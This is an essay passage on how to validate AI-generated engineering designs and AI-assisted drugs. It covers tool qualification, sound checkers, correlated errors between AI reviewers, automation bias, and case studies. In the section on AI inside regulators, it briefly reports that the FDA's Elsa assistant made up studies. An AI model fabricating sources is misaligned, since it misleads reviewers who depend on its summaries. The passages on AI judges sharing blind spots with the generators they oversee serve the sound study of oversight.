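Blind prediction prevents people from adjusting their answers after seeing the result. The best-known example is CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not published, or will soon determine. Research groups receive only the sequence of each protein's building blocks and submit their predictions before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. In 2020, this process gave biologists strong grounds to believe that AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, was far more accurate than earlier methods.

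Aircraft engineers have a similar tradition in the AIAA's drag prediction workshops. Raj counts seven from 2001 to 2022. Participants calculate the forces on the same aircraft shape under the same conditions, so the organisers can compare many programs at once. The 2009 workshop was blind, because participants submitted their results before anyone had tested the shape, NASA's Common Research Model, in a wind tunnel. Later workshops used the same shape after the measurements were available. In 2016, participants submitted 54 sets of results for one case, and the total drag varied by less than 10 counts. Yet the simulations predicted more lift at a given angle than the tests had shown, so close agreement between programs does not guarantee that they are right.

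These contests have an important limitation as a model for AI-generated designs, because the organisers choose what the participants must predict. A method can do well on those cases and still overestimate the performance of designs its own search selects. To test a generator fairly, its users would have to let it search as usual, then lodge the chosen design and its predicted failure load and strains with someone else before testing the bracket to failure. Without the predicted strains, errors that cancel out in the failure load could go unnoticed.

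A complete register reveals missing failures. Before each test, an outside body numbers the design, records the generator version and the prediction, and expects a result. If the manufacturer discards a specimen, the entry stays in the register with the reason, so the four missing brackets would be visible. But a manufacturer could test designs privately first and register only those that passed. An outside laboratory can make this harder by choosing brackets at random from the production list and measuring them itself.

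Outside checks work only if the checkers are independent enough. METR ran its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI supplied the access, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account because it drew on sensitive information. That arrangement falls short of what IEEE calls managerial independence. A laboratory that gets most of its income from one manufacturer could face similar pressure.

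Each generator version also needs a fresh record, even if the underlying model stays the same. For example, if engineers raise the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000, the winner's average overestimate in the earlier example grows from 1.8 to 2.7 kN. Readers couldn't see this change in a record that doesn't state the number of candidates. Building a new record can take hundreds of tests, even to support a modest claim about rare defects.

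The manufacturer could save money by checking the new version's predictions against results from brackets already broken in earlier tests. But if the developers used those results to train the new version, its predictions are no longer blind, and they might match only because the generator is reproducing its training data. The manufacturer would then have to show that the developers kept the old results out of the training data, or break some new brackets.

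## Can automatic checks or a second AI do the reviewer's work?

Building a fresh record for every generator version is expensive, so a manufacturer might prefer to check each new design automatically, with an ordinary program or a second AI. The rules for airborne software already offer a similar choice. A developer may write code with any tool if somebody then verifies everything the tool produced. To rely on the output without a full manual check, the developer must first qualify the tool, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. RTCA published the qualification process in 2011 as DO-330, alongside DO-178C, and the FAA accepts it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

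### Five levels of tool qualification

DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the airborne software is and what harm a faulty tool could do. A tool that writes code could introduce an error, while a tool that only checks code could miss one. A checking tool needs more scrutiny if the developer also uses its results to justify dropping other work. For example, a developer might leave out the code for handling division by zero because a tool has proved that the program never does it. The table follows the matrix in *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* by LDRA, which sells testing tools.

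| Use of the tool | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks, and the result also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the tool's user can do all the work. The user writes down what the tool has to do, shows that it does this where the engineers will use it, and considers whether its known faults matter. Pothon's guide to the standard, *DO-330/ED-215* (2013), notes that this requires no data from the tool's developer. From TQL-4 upwards, somebody must also describe every function of the tool, document its architecture and verify that it meets its requirements. For a tool that writes airborne code, Pothon estimates that the effort is close to that of developing the airborne software itself.

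The standard requires evidence about how such a tool was built because an error can stay hidden until a particular input triggers it. Regulators judge airborne software by how it was developed for the same reason.

Qualification also covers only the tool's use on one system. Changing the tool requires analysing what the change affects and repeating some of the verification.

A record of past use can help in one case. Suppose a developer qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5 and continues with its other checks. If those checks never find an error, the developer may propose to drop them and use the tool's service history as part of the evidence for TQL-4. A generator's users might want to use a prediction record in a similar way, but this tool only checks software, and the developer has already qualified it once. Pothon thinks service history may remain very difficult to use as evidence for airborne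 software itself.

### A language model that writes code

If a language model wrote the software for the automatic trim computer at level A, and the developer wanted to skip the checks on its code, the model would need to be qualified at TQL-1. A conventional code generator can reach that level because it translates a formal model, such as a control diagram, by fixed rules. Its developers list every rule, verify that each is correct, and test that the program follows it. A language model has no such list because its behaviour comes from training, so the developer would have nothing to verify it against in the way DO-330 expects.

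ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, makes the related objection that AI results are probabilistic and fit poorly with a process built around predictable tools. It concludes that until the standard changes, "we need a human in the loop". Fixing the model's version and settings would make its output more repeatable, but the repeated answer could still be wrong.

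A language model that only looks for errors in code would need to be qualified at TQL-5, which does not require evidence about how the model was trained. The developer would still have to define which errors the model detects and show that it detects them. ELISA asks whether anyone can estimate how many errors such a tool misses and how many false alarms it raises.

The practical option today is to treat the model's code as an unverified draft and meet every level A objective as usual. The model saves time in writing the code, but not in verifying it.

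Recent official statements leave the existing approach largely unchanged. Like that approach, EASA's paper of September 2026 says that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. In the United States, the FAA has no rule or advisory circular for assessing AI-based aircraft design under Part 25, according to *BWB and AI* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions. The consultancy expects that AI-generated design data will have to meet the existing requirements.

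New standards may fill part of the gap. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard planned for the end of 2026, but this mainly concerns machine learning inside aircraft systems.

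### A sound checker for an untrusted generator

A developer can also leave the generator unqualified and qualify a second tool that checks its output. According to Pothon, the checker must cover every objective that applies to the output, the engineers must set it up correctly, and the generator must not be able to interfere with it. A single error must also not affect both tools, which could happen if they share a software library. Separate teams or different technical methods reduce that risk.

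Tan uses this idea for a type of acceptance gate that needs no statistics. Engineers write the requirement as a formal condition, and a program checks each design against it. The checker is sound if every design it accepts meets the condition. Even if 99 of every 100 brackets fail the condition, a sound checker rejects all 99, and the manufacturer loses only computing time. A sound checker may also reject good designs, so the manufacturer needs a fallback, such as generating another design or having an engineer draw the part.

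Unlike statistical admission, this gate does not require a population of similar designs or a fixed generator version, so it suits one-off designs if a sound checker exists.

The clearest examples come from mathematics and logic. Some programs search an enormous number of combinations, and when they report that no solution exists, they can also output a proof for a separate program to check step by step. Engineers have formally verified some of these checkers. The bracket is harder to check automatically. A program can measure the bolt holes, the thickness of the metal and the space that has to stay clear. But to check that the bracket holds 20 kN, it has to calculate stresses, and the result is only as accurate as the model of the metal and the joints. The manufacturer then needs evidence that the new bracket lies within that model's validity domain, just as it would without the gate.

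Even a perfect checker guarantees only that a program meets the formal condition. Suppose the condition for the trim monitor is that the motor must lose power within half a second of any movement the computer did not order. A generator could satisfy it with a monitor that never lets the motor run. The checker would correctly accept this program, although the aircraft would have no automatic trim. Engineers would notice this obvious problem and add a condition, but they might miss a gap in the conditions that matters only when a sensor freezes.

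Tan separates the question of whether a formal condition captures the real requirement from the question of whether the checker applies that condition correctly. Mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether the checker is correct. But when the requirement is written in ordinary language, people usually have to judge whether the condition captures it, and official approval of the condition does not prove that it is complete.

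A gate can also create a gap in the review. If managers tell the reviewers to look only at what the gate does not cover, everybody has to agree on what it covers. Otherwise, a reviewer may assume that the gate checks access to the bolts, while the programmer assumes that the reviewer does.

### Tan's wing-spar study

Tan tried the approach on a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of a wing spar, the main beam that runs along a wing. The segment was fixed at one end and had stiffeners and weight-saving holes. Before the run, Tan divided the structural analysis into 17 units of work and set the role of AI, the tools and the acceptance rules for each.

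| Arrangement | Units |
|---|---|
| AI produces the result, and a deterministic gate admits or rejects it | 1 |
| Established software does the work without AI | 6 |
| AI drafts, and a person accepts or rejects the draft | 4 |
| A person decides, with AI advice | 6 |

The gate checked a program that draws the spar's geometry. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program without access to the checker or to an engineer's reference program. The gate ran the program, loaded the resulting shape in a fresh process and measured features such as outlines, holes and stiffeners. Tan had first tested the gate on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of the reference program, and it gave the expected decision every time. The AI-written program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. If the gate had rejected three attempts, an engineer would have had to write the program and pass it through the same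 gate.

The geometry then went to conventional finite element software. Engineers repeat such a calculation with smaller elements to see whether the answer settles, which is called mesh convergence. Tan's rule allowed the stress to change by no more than 5% between the medium mesh, with 12,152 elements, and the fine mesh, with 47,046. These are the results in megapascals (MPa) for one ultimate load case:

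| Part of the spar | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web (the upright wall) | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% |
| Flange (the strips along the edges) | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% |
| Stiffeners | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% |

The flange metal yields at 469 MPa, so even the higher stress was only 53% of the limit. But the stress in the flange and stiffeners was still rising as the mesh became finer, and the rule allowed a pass only for a settled result. All four stress criteria therefore went to human judgement. The buckling results had settled and passed.

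The study also produced an example of an incomplete formal rule. Tan had expected an artificial stress peak where the spar is clamped and had excluded that region. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the model applies the load, and the rule did not cover that end. A later calculation excluding both ends gave nearly equal flange stresses of 179.4 and 179.7 MPa. If Tan had been free to change the rule after seeing this, the flange could have passed. The stiffener result did not settle even after a similar exclusion, and still changed by about 13%.

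One run with one admitted program doesn't show how often the model would succeed, and 32 test cases don't prove that the gate is sound. Tan did not show that the operating system isolated the AI-written code from the rest of the process. Nobody built or broke a spar, repeated the solver runs independently, or compared the time taken with that of manual work. Tan also approved the rules, judged the results and wrote the study, so the review lacked the independence that certification would need. The study still shows that engineers can build and operate such a gate, and that it can make them stop when a number looks good but the evidence is incomplete.

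### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Where nobody can write a sound automatic checker, a second AI could look for faults in the design. How much protection it adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first AI.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested the corresponding assumption for human programmers, that independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. On a million further inputs, the programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In a later analysis,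 Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that programs with quite different faults could fail together because certain inputs were hard for everyone.

Language models often learn from similar data, which gives them another reason to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

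Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the researchers measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

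Neither study involved engineering designs, so their percentages don't transfer to brackets, but the effect could still be large. Suppose a generator leaves a serious fault in 20 of 1,000 designs, and a second AI misses 10% of faults in general. Two faulty designs get through if the generator's faults are typical, but ten get through if the second AI shares the generator's blind spots and misses half of them. A supplier who tests the second AI on faults that people planted in good designs may never see this difference.

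### Faults that AI reviewers find

AI reviewers find faults that people miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. In OpenAI's own evaluation, it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. However, it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

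In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's own tests and an automated testing service had missed it. The developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

This is a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but a weaker reason to remove a human one. When an AI reports a fault, an engineer can confirm it by running the program or breaking the bracket. When it reports no fault, the engineer needs to know how often it misses faults. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of faulty brackets, the manufacturer would need to test it on 299 brackets with known faults, and it would have to catch them all. If one bracket in 200 is faulty, finding that many would mean examining about 60,000 brackets by a trusted method.

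### When people trust the machine too much

A manufacturer could keep a human reviewer who receives the AI's findings and makes the decision. This works only if the reviewer would notice when the AI is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. The instruments showed all the students the same information, and some students also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

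Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

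The table shows how much protection the doctors provided when a suggestion was wrong, but not how often a real system would mislead them, because the researchers deliberately included wrong suggestions.

Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied people who judged the tone of reviews or answered logic questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. An AI that explains why it made a rib thin could therefore make a reviewer more confident in the design even if the rib is unsafe.

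EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the AI's, a remedy Tan also mentions. This protects their independence but gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. A manufacturer could also insert known faults into the designs under review and count how many the reviewers catch.

### AI inside the regulators

Regulators' staff face the same temptation. In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for employees, including scientific reviewers. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels, and that staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols. In July, CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa make up studies. The FDA said using it was voluntary. In December, the agency offered staff more autonomous AI systems, also optional,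 for work that included pre-approval reviews.

Summarising a long report is different from deciding whether a drug works. A reviewer can check a summary against its source, but one who reads only the summary will not notice a death that it leaves out. The published claims about saved time do not show whether reviewers find more or fewer problems in an application when they use Elsa.

Aviation's published rules on AI are mostly administrative. The FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024) tells employees to discuss their use of generative AI with their manager and to use only approved software. DOT (2026), a policy of the FAA's parent department, covers the department's own AI but not AI that regulated companies use or develop, so a manufacturer can't learn from it what evidence the FAA would want about an AI design generator.

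Companies and regulators may miss the same flaws if both rely on language models. For example, if a sponsor drafts its application with one model and an FDA reviewer summarises it with a similar one, both models might overlook the same weakness in the argument.

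## What has happened when AI-generated designs met outside review?

In 2026, the China Classification Society (CCS) approved the concept of an AI-designed floating foundation for a 20-megawatt (MW) wind turbine. Classification societies check ships and offshore structures against published rules, much as aviation authorities check aircraft. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe the AI system, The AI Engineer, in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*. They built it mainly at Zhejiang University. The approval is good evidence about this one design. Yu, Tao and colleagues argue that it also validates the system's automatic reviewer, but it provides very little evidence about that reviewer.

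### A floating foundation for a wind turbine

A language model directs The AI Engineer, but conventional engineering programs do the calculations. The user describes the turbine, the sea conditions and the rules in ordinary language. The system then works in steps:

1. An optimisation program starts from a published reference platform, removes steel that carries little load and adds steel where the stress is high.
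2. The system widens the layout for a more powerful turbine but keeps the depth in the water the same. The first estimate of the widening is the square root of the ratio of the two powers, so going from 5 MW to 20 MW would double the horizontal dimensions.
3. A second optimisation program adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses over 100 rounds. It looks for the lightest structure that satisfies limits on strength, fatigue, resonance and tilt. The average tilt in operation, for example, may not exceed 5 degrees.
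4. A simulator calculates how the turbine, platform and mooring lines respond together to wind and waves.

If a program crashes or a result breaks a limit, the system picks a prepared correction, such as a finer mesh, and repeats the step. The language model therefore replaces much of engineers' work moving data between programs and diagnosing failures. The shape comes from optimisation methods that predate generative AI.

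Yu and colleagues compared the result with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years.

| | AI-generated design | TuQiang |
|---|---|---|
| Steel per megawatt | 255.5 tonnes | 278 tonnes |
| Capital cost per kilowatt | 18,197 yuan | 19,800 yuan |

Both savings are 8.1%. For the whole foundation, the AI-generated design would need about 450 tonnes less steel. But these figures are calculated for a structure nobody has built, and some costs may appear only when a shipyard plans the welding. The comparison isn't independent, because TuQiang's chief scientist and chief engineer are among the paper's authors. They could supply accurate data about the baseline, but they also had an interest in the result.

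### What the internal reviewer measures

The Automated Reviewer scores each candidate from 0 to 100 on five qualities and combines the scores with fixed weights: 30% for steel use, 25% for unit cost, and 15% each for capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life. The system stops searching when a candidate has a total of at least 85, has no single score below 60, and has passed the separate checks on strength, tilt, resonance and fatigue.

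More than half of the total therefore concerns steel and cost. A design with a fatigue score of only 60 and perfect scores for everything else would get 94, higher than the 91 of the design that went to CCS. A high total is mostly a sign of an economical design. The separate checks would still apply, so a high total wouldn't by itself get an unsafe foundation accepted.

Yu and colleagues set the threshold of 85 at the 90th percentile of scores among earlier projects that had passed regulatory review. About nine in ten of those approved projects therefore scored below it, so it can't be the boundary between designs that pass and designs that fail.

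To test the reviewer, the team scored the 11 floating wind projects in its reference fleet again under the published rules of another classification society, DNV. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 means the projects rank in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. With 11 projects, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the true agreement could be weak or very strong. The average difference between the scores was 3.9 points. The paper also reports close agreement for 89% of projects, but no whole number of projects out of 11 gives that percentage.

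The team did the second scoring itself, so the comparison measures how well two of its own methods agree. The team also used the same projects to calibrate the Automated Reviewer, which makes agreement more likely than on new projects. A new 20 MW foundation is at the upper end of the fleet's range of 2 to 20 MW.

### What CCS examined

The team submitted its highest-scoring candidate with drawings and calculations of stability, motion, strength and mooring. A CCS panel, which could also suggest improvements, asked three rounds of questions. The first round covered the basis of the design and its stability, the second covered strength and fatigue life, and the third covered moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. The team answered with additional analyses and revised the design before CCS issued the certificate.

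The certificate is an Approval in Principle, which confirms that a design is feasible and meets the relevant rules at the concept stage. Yu and colleagues report that the system's logs helped them trace each question to the calculation behind it. This is useful for outside reviewers, who cannot ask a generator why it chose a dimension.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the internal threshold is a "faithful predictor" of professional judgement, and that the system can now screen thousands of candidates with confidence. One pass cannot support these conclusions, because by the zero-failure calculation, a single success shows with 95% confidence only that more than 5% of such designs would pass. That figure also applies to the whole process rather than to the internal score alone, since people answered the panel and revised the design after the internal reviewer had scored it.

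CCS also did not review a lower-scoring design for comparison. If it had also approved a candidate with a score of 65, the score would not have predicted the outcome. The approval might equally be due to the simulations and strength checks, which every final candidate must pass regardless of score. A fairer test would be to send CCS several designs with high and low scores, without revealing the scores, and compare the outcomes. This would be expensive, but Tan's acceptance gates need the same kind of calibration. The optimizer's curse makes such a test more important if the system screens thousands of candidates.

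The team says the approval doesn't replace detailed design, inspection during fabrication or final approval. The system doesn't produce welding plans, weld inspection schedules or plans for lifting the structure in the yard. The effects of breaking waves and other violent local loads still have to be tested in a wave basin or simulated with much more computation. The language model's choices can also vary from run to run, so the team recommends repeated runs and fixed tool versions for regulatory submissions. It wants the engineer who submits a design to remain accountable for it.

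Yu and colleagues expect the method to transfer to aircraft structures and landing gear, where good simulators and certification standards exist. They haven't demonstrated this, and the certificate covers a much earlier stage than an aircraft's type certificate.

### Antennas, rocket engines and aircraft parts

Unlike the wind foundation, some computer-generated hardware has been built and used. In March 2006, NASA launched three small Space Technology 5 satellites with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm bent and branched a wire in simulation, kept the shapes with the best radio coverage, and produced antennas that looked like unfolded paper clips.

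When the planned orbit changed, the antenna had to meet new requirements, and the team produced a new design in about a month. The team then measured real antennas on a model of the satellite. A pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. Antennas suit this approach well because simulators accurately predict how simple wires behave and a laboratory can measure each new shape before launch.

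Rocket engines are harder to predict. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has developed a program called Noyron that generates engines from physical formulas and design rules written down by engineers. It is more like an elaborate design handbook than a language model. In June 2024, the company fired a printed copper engine with a design thrust of 5 kN at a British test site and said that it performed as expected. In December, it fired an aerospike, a different type of engine, with the same design thrust. A match between predicted and measured thrust is encouraging, but tests that last only seconds provide little evidence of how many firings an engine can survive. Thrust can also be correct while part of the wall is hotter than predicted, just as the C-141's total drag hid two errors.

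For McClelland's instrument mounts at NASA, engineers could check the calculated reduction in stress by fitting strain gauges to both versions and loading them.

None of these examples is a flight-critical part designed by a generative AI system and certified by an aviation authority. Such a part may exist without the public knowing, because an aircraft's type certificate doesn't record which software shaped its parts. Older optimisation software has contributed to certified aircraft. Airbus used it, for example, on ribs in the leading edge of the A380's wing. Engineers interpreted the results and drew the final ribs, which the authorities assessed like any other structure.

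### Rentosertib, a drug with an AI-selected target

AI-designed drugs have had much more outside testing because they cannot advance without trials in people. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is one of the clearest cases, since AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as a possible cause of scarring. A second AI system then generated molecules to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, these molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with a particular part of the protein and fill a deep pocket beside it. The developers took about 18 months from starting the search for a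 target to choosing a candidate. People carried out the laboratory work, the animal studies and a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

The Phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, compared three doses with a placebo in 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was to assess safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. The table gives results from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

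| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (ml) in the group that took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml in the drug's favour. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to 250 ml. The result is promising, but it could still be due to chance because this range includes zero.

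In *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (2025), Buntz reports that only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% of those on placebo. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the same disease. Patients who were not taking standard drugs for scarring gained more, 187.8 ml on average, but they were a subset of an already small group. The trial's acknowledged limitations are its small size, its short duration and the similarity of its patients.

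A Phase III trial is now testing rentosertib's predicted benefit. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced a randomised, double-blind trial in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the trial will run at 47 sites in China and will mainly measure how quickly patients lose lung capacity over a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug. The trial's lead investigator expects final approval in three to four years if all goes well.

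The company says it also uses AI to predict the results of its trials. If it filed a forecast for this trial with an outside body before the results were known, the forecast would be a useful entry in a prediction record, because it would concern patients' health and not only the molecule.

### Zasocitinib and the meaning of "AI-designed"

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is further along, but AI's part in it is less clear. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* says that the drug was "designed with AI" but not how much AI contributed. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the molecule with the software company Schrödinger, whose programs rely heavily on physics to calculate how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein. Takeda later bought it for $4 billion upfront. AI did not discover the drug's target, the enzyme TYK2, which Bristol Myers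 Squibb's Sotyktu already blocks.

Takeda tested zasocitinib against a placebo and against apremilast, an existing pill, in two Phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients in total. Takeda reported these results after 16 weeks:

| Patients with clear or almost clear skin | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (693 patients) | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| Second trial (1,108 patients) | 69% | 30% | 13% |

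The two trials had very similar results, and the differences from placebo are far too large to be due to chance. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. Takeda reported no new safety concerns. The most common side effects in the two placebo-controlled trials were respiratory infections, colds and acne.

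In September 2026, the FDA accepted Takeda's application for zasocitinib for priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. The EMA has also started its review. An executive told Fierce Biotech, in *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*, that he was not surprised to see the drug's biochemical findings translate into benefits for patients. His confidence was reasonable because the drug's target was already proven. The same success would have been more surprising for rentosertib, whose target had not been proven.

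### Programmes that failed

Trials have also stopped several drugs that AI helped develop. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that sells AI services, lists the following outcomes.

| Drug and disease | Part played by software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Exscientia's AI helped to design the molecule | Abandoned after Phase 1, disclosed in January 2022 |
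| BEN-2293, eczema | BenevolentAI's system proposed the target | Met its safety goal but did not reduce itch or inflammation enough in a trial with 91 adults |
| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Recursion's AI matched an existing molecule to the disease | Ended in May 2025 despite an encouraging early signal |
| SGR-2921, leukaemia | Schrödinger's physics-based software helped to design the molecule | Ended in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in Phase 1 |

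BEN-2293 was tolerable but failed because its target was a poor choice. REC-994 is a reason for caution about rentosertib. In REC-994's Phase 2 trial, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo, but *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of the field's failures, attributes the programme's end partly to limited efficacy.

Verge Genomics expected its drug for the nerve disease ALS to lower a marker of nerve damage in the blood, but the marker rose, so the prediction clearly failed. DSP-1181 is harder to classify as a failed prediction. IntuitionLabs quotes the explanation that the drug did not meet the study's criteria, while *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says that it had a favourable safety profile and that decisions to stop developing a drug can also depend on competitors and business strategy. To show whether the generator was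 wrong, a prediction record would need to include the criteria set before the trial.

In most of these cases, the company ended the programme before any regulator considered approval. The outside check was the trial itself, which had a comparison group and goals the company set in advance. SGR-2921 failed earlier, while doctors were still looking for a safe dose.

### How success rates compare

The best-known comparison with other drugs is already out of date. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules from companies that specialise in AI and reported a Phase 1 success rate of 80 to 90%. *Redefining drug discovery* gives the count as 21 successes among the 24 molecules that had completed the phase by the end of 2023. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 97%, entirely above the industry's 52%. In Phase 2, the rate was about 40%, compared with the industry's 29%, but it came from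 only about ten molecules, too few to distinguish between the two rates.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, suggests a reason for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mainly tests a molecule's properties, which AI seems to be good at getting right. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, a biological question that AI has not made noticeably easier. The review also notes that the sample was small and not random. If this explanation is right, a generator could have an excellent Phase 1 record that is only weak evidence of how its molecules will do in Phase 2.

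The latest count comes from an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, apparently *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* by Haque and Sai-Palm. IntuitionLabs reports the count as 117 treatments from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2. A drug can complete a phase and still fail it, so these are not success rates. The 52 that had completed only Phase 1 had not necessarily failed, since many may still have been in Phase 2 or waiting to start it.

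The count is also broader than the one from 2024, because it includes "AI-enabled" treatments, for which AI may only have sped up part of the search. It could include rentosertib, which AI designed, zasocitinib, to which AI contributed an unclear amount, and REC-994, an old molecule for which AI found a new use. Anyone judging a particular generator would have to separate these cases.

No AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a molecule, so the count depends on how each source defines such a drug. If the agency approves zasocitinib in early 2027, some people will call it the first AI-designed medicine, and others will credit chemists and physics-based modeling.

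## Does a good record earn a designer less outside scrutiny?

European aviation authorities already check less of a company's evidence if its earlier projects went well. The arrangement covers companies, not AI generators, but it is the closest existing model for crediting a generator for its record. Under rule 21.B.100, EASA decides how involved to be in each certification project. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has its own version, and its *21.B.100 Level of involvement* lists four factors the authority must consider: novel features, complexity, criticality, and the performance and experience of the design organisation.

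### How EASA decides what to check itself

The manufacturer first sorts its compliance evidence into groups, such as everything that shows a seat bracket can carry its static load. It then proposes how closely the authority should examine each group. The authority decides, considering how likely the group is to contain an unnoticed breach of the rules and how much harm the breach could do.

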